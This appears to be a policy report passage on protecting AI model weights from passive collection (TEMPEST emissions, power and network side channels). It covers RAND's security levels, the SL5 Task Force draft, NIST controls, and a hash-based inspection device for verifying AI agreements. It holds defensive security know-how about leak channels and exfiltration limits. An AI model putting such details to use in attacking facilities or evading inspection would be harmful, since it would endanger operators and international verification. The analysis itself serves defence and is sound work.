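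### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND defines each security level by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Measures that bear on passive collection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of weights in storage and on untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Stronger encryption of stored weights, guarded data centers |
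| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Sweeps for hidden devices, no sharing of machines with other organizations |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | A separate room away from windows and thin walls, a hardware limit on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Full protection against TEMPEST attacks |

RAND's scheme hardly addresses stray emissions below SL4, although SL3 already covers some other routes. At SL3, RAND suggests monthly sweeps and bans shared machines, which would stop attacks such as GATEBLEED, in which another tenant on the same machine times the processor. At SL4, RAND asks for protection against only "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". A cloud company fails to meet even this requirement if it can't give a customer's hardware its own room. A separate room is a sensible minimum, but Zhan and colleagues found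 that an ordinary wall is a weak defence against radio.

At SL4, RAND also wants hardware to limit everything that leaves through network connections, to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. It advises companies to count each weight as 4 bits, because a thief could plausibly still use a copy that coarse. For a trillion weights, the limit would be

0.05 × 4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6,300 bits per second

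RAND recommends a further safety margin of at least a factor of ten, which lowers the limit to about 630. At that rate, leaking the weights would take 200 years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take less than half a second, so the limit protects weights but not keys. It also does not address radio waves or signals on a power cable.

RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not a compliance regime, so a company that says it has reached SL3 may not have passed any official test. A later RAND report defines five matching levels for protecting the ideas behind a model.

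### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out what the top level, SL5, would require in practice. It published version 0.1 of its standard, labelled a preliminary draft, in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of public research. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

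The draft puts every computer with access to protected secrets on a network without outside connections, inside secure areas called Red Zones. The machines that handle the weights form smaller isolated groups called Weight Enclaves. Red Zones follow the applicable parts of ICD 705, the US government's rules for secure rooms.

| Requirement | What it should prevent | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
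| Radio shielding around Red Zones, no wireless devices, no windows unless safety codes demand them | Reception of radio signals outside | How strictly to classify the zones |
| Shielded racks for machines that process the weights | Reception from elsewhere in the building | Whether racks need the full NSA 94-106 specification or a weaker one |
| Dedicated power conditioning | Analysis of the power line | How to isolate power and cooling that several Red Zones share |
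| Hardened, alarmed conduits for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone | Taps on cables | Whether rack, room or building should separate an enclave from its surroundings |
| Two encryptors from different makers on every link between sites | Reading of intercepted traffic | Whether long links can be secure against a leading state at all |

The draft's conduit rule is stricter than the government's, which applies only to unencrypted traffic. The draft also requires encryption between the AI chips, which would protect back-end traffic that may currently cross the hall unencrypted.

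The power rule is the least convincing. If "power conditioning" means line filters, it wouldn't hide the slow rhythm of training steps. Energy storage could, but the draft's emissions rules don't mention it. A site could probably satisfy the rules and still reveal to its electric utility when it was training.

It would also be hard to show that a company had met the radio rules. The draft refers to a 1992 government memorandum whose title, *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements*, suggests that it covers testing equipment rather than building rooms. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the result. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

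The encryptors raise a similar problem. They have to meet the US standard FIPS 140-3, but Jaikaran and Benson point out that this version, unlike its predecessor, does not mention TEMPEST. A certificate alone may therefore not show whether readable text leaks onto the encrypted side, as it did at the French embassy in 1960. The NSA certifies encryptors to a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get those.

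One rule that would change how companies train forbids direct network links between Weight Enclaves and requires each enclave to fit in a single facility. Any transfer too large for the outgoing data limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Gradients would then no longer cross outside cables, where a listener could record them. But sites could exchange results perhaps once a day instead of at every step, which may make training across several sites impractical.

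The timetable may also be too slow. The draft is mainly intended for a company close to fully automating its AI research. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors. If either forecast is right, a company could have the models that most need protection before it has anywhere secure enough to run them.

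### NIST's controls

The SL5 Standard builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that US agencies must work from and many companies adopt voluntarily. Control PE-19 calls for protecting systems from leaking information through electromagnetic emissions. The level of protection depends on how secret the information is and on the organization's policies and risk tolerance, according to the NIST text reproduced in *PE-19 Information Leakage*. An optional addition, PE-19(1), applies the government's own emissions policies. UpGuard's *PE-19* describes the control as countermeasures in proportion to risk, so a company that doesn't consider itself a target could reasonably do very little. The control covers only electromagnetic signals, not sound, heat or the size and timing of messages.

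STIG Viewer reproduces an older version of PE-19 with the code P0, which NIST used for controls outside its standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Even an organization that applied the strictest set would get no protection against emissions unless it added PE-19 itself. The SL5 draft does this by including PE-19(1).

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found the same weakness in a wider survey. The think tank compared common standards, including NIST's, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a training site that has one owner and one user, and concluded that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emanations outside classified settings. It advises companies to start from NIST's high-impact set of controls and adapt it until an AI-specific standard exists. This is sensible advice, but a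 company that follows it could easily overlook PE-19.

NIST has begun to write guidance specifically for AI data centers. It published the first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July 2026 and invited comments until September 25. The draft doesn't discuss emanations. It mentions side channels only as a risk of sharing hardware and as a way for passwords to leak from the management chips in servers. It notes that these chips collect detailed readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed, but doesn't mention that the readings could reveal a training run.

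Part of the omission is deliberate, because the draft leaves the building, the site's perimeter, and the power and cooling systems to a separate project. But emissions concern both projects, since they start in the chips that SP 800-239 covers and escape through walls and cables outside its scope. They will go unaddressed if each project's team leaves them to the other.

The draft also overstates the protection that confidential computing offers. It says the technology keeps data isolated even from the data center's operator, but the memory-bus attacks of 2025 showed that an operator can break that isolation. RAND had already warned in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs didn't protect against physical attacks.

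### The TEMPEST memorandum

In a memorandum for Senator Ron Wyden dated January 27, 2026, Jaikaran and Benson reported that they could not find a current, uniform policy on emanations across the federal government. A 1981 policy made the head of each agency responsible for TEMPEST risks and had the NSA provide guidance. The defence and energy departments mention TEMPEST in their rules, but it is unclear how far they apply those rules or check compliance. Jaikaran and Benson worked from unclassified material, so agencies may well have stricter rules that are classified.

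The Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) released the memorandum with a letter of March 4, in which Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate. The GAO last reviewed the subject in 1986, and that review didn't assess whether the countermeasures worked. Wyden and Brown ask how large the threat is to companies and the public, what it would cost to build protection into phones and computers, and whether the government could release more information to help the private sector defend itself. The last question may matter most to an AI company, because the government's limits on emissions are secret.

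New duties for AI companies would probably require a new law. Jaikaran and Benson found no statute that deals comprehensively with TEMPEST in manufactured equipment. The Federal Trade Commission can act against careless handling of customers' data, and the Federal Communications Commission can set some standards for home electronics. Neither power was designed to control emanations, and neither clearly covers the construction of a training hall.

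### What companies disclose

Security staff at the leading AI companies know about these risks. The SL5 draft thanks Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security officer. These acknowledgements don't imply that either of them endorses the draft or that either company has built a shielded hall. The measures companies have made public, such as padded chatbot traffic and Oracle's planned radio monitoring, address narrower problems.

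Companies have a good reason not to describe their physical defences, so their silence doesn't show whether they have any. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, considers today's AI hardware probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. Independent researchers have difficulty testing chips because the designs are secret. The report also warns that the data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by the most advanced states.

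Laboratory experiments and older operations against governments show that such spying works. In one of RAND's examples, the CIA used microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up the sound of a cipher machine. The public record discussed so far includes no comparable case at an AI facility. This isn't very reassuring, because a passive listener leaves no trace and companies can keep quiet about the breaches they do notice. Most AI companies don't have to report incidents, according to IAPS. After a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government.

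### Which defences should come first

Ordinary hacking is usually the easier way to steal a secret. Jaikaran and Benson write that it succeeds so often that spies need indirect methods only in the most unusual circumstances. It can also reach isolated networks. RAND cites 17 families of malware that crossed into such networks on USB devices over 15 years, all suspected state operations. One expert told RAND that tests on classified networks detected about 300 unintended communications with the outside a year. Insiders are another easy way to get secrets. A company would therefore spend its money badly if it shielded its data halls but neglected password security and the risk from its staff.

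The main argument for acting early on emissions is that a company can't quickly move a building or redesign a chip, whereas it can change its passwords in a day and its software in months. IAPS argues that security is cheaper and simpler to include at the outset, and that some features can't be added later. Thiergart and colleagues say the same of chips, because a customer can't influence a finished design. Passive collection also becomes more attractive as other defences improve. Jaikaran and Benson note that a foreign intelligence service may prefer it where malware or a planted sensor would risk discovery.

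A simple rule shows what the choice depends on. Building a defence in now is cheaper on average if

cost now < chance of needing it × cost of adding it later

Suppose that shielding costs $40 million during construction and $200 million afterwards. Building it in from the start makes sense if the company thinks there is more than a 20% chance of needing it. This calculation leaves out the computing time lost during a retrofit and whatever a spy collects before then, both of which favor acting early. But it also assumes that the shielding will suit future racks. Power per rack has risen so fast that an expensive enclosure could be obsolete within one generation of chips.

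Companies may also apply the rule differently from governments. IAPS expects companies to spend too little on security because they don't bear the harm a theft does to competitors and national security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program for hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the United States could reach that level if doing so became strategically important.

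The two sides disagree less than it seems, because hacking defences mainly need money from this year's security budget, while the slow measures need space in the building plans. It makes sense to spend most of the security budget on defending against hackers and insiders, and to settle early only what would be very expensive to change later, including the distance to the fence, separate rooms and power feeds, space for energy storage, and the chip features that a company asks its suppliers for. Full shielding around every rack can wait until someone has measured how much a training hall leaks.

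### The conflict with inspection

Anything that hides a training run from spies could also hide it from inspectors checking an international agreement on AI. If energy storage smooths the power draw measured at the site boundary, an inspector can ask for a second meter between the storage and the computers, but that meter would be inside the area the operator is trying to seal.

The SL5 draft makes such access awkward. It allows no wireless devices in a Red Zone, so an inspector's sensor would need a cable, and every cable through the shield is a possible leak. Anyone without the company's highest clearance needs a constant escort. The readings are also sensitive, because a sensor that samples fast enough to recognize what one GPU is doing may also record traces of the model's design. A spy could then steal the readings instead of using an antenna to collect that information.

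One solution is to suppress the accidental signals and give inspectors a deliberate one that both sides can check. Cankaya and colleagues propose this for network links in an April 2026 paper published by Oxford's AI governance initiative. Their device would sit on every connection between the AI cluster and the outside world and calculate hashes of the traffic. Hashes are short fingerprints that anyone with the data can compute, but that nobody can feasibly use to recover the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

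Later, the inspectors could pick some of the hashes and demand the matching data. The operator would send it to a secure verification facility, which could rerun the declared work and compare the results without showing the inspectors the data. If the operator had changed the data, its hash would no longer match.

Neither the operator nor the inspectors would trust a device built by the other. Cankaya and colleagues therefore put a passive splitter on the fibre to the inspectors, so that the operator can record everything sent down it and confirm that it contains only the agreed hashes. The device also overwrites the parts of each message's header that could hide a secret code, and evens out the timing. The replacement values have to be random, but whoever chose them could use them as a code, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Cankaya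 and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

This is better for the operator than letting inspectors measure radio emissions or power use, because the operator can see exactly what it reveals. But the device can't detect undeclared training inside the facility. It is meant only to stop the results from leaving unnoticed, and it depends on other inspectors to make sure there are no hidden cables or transmitters. The device also doesn't restrict users' prompts, which can contain almost anything, including coded instructions.

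The proposal also creates new secrets to guard. In the arrangement the paper illustrates, the device handles traffic after decryption, so its emissions could expose users' text. The operator must also keep all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. A fully used 100-gigabit link would generate almost 100 petabytes of data in 90 days, and that archive would be an obvious target.

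The scheme suits a site that answers users' requests over the network much better than it suits a Weight Enclave. Under the SL5 draft, the largest transfers between enclaves, including copies of the weights, would travel on encrypted disks, so they would never pass through a network tap. Inspectors would need a separate way to account for every disk that crossed the boundary.
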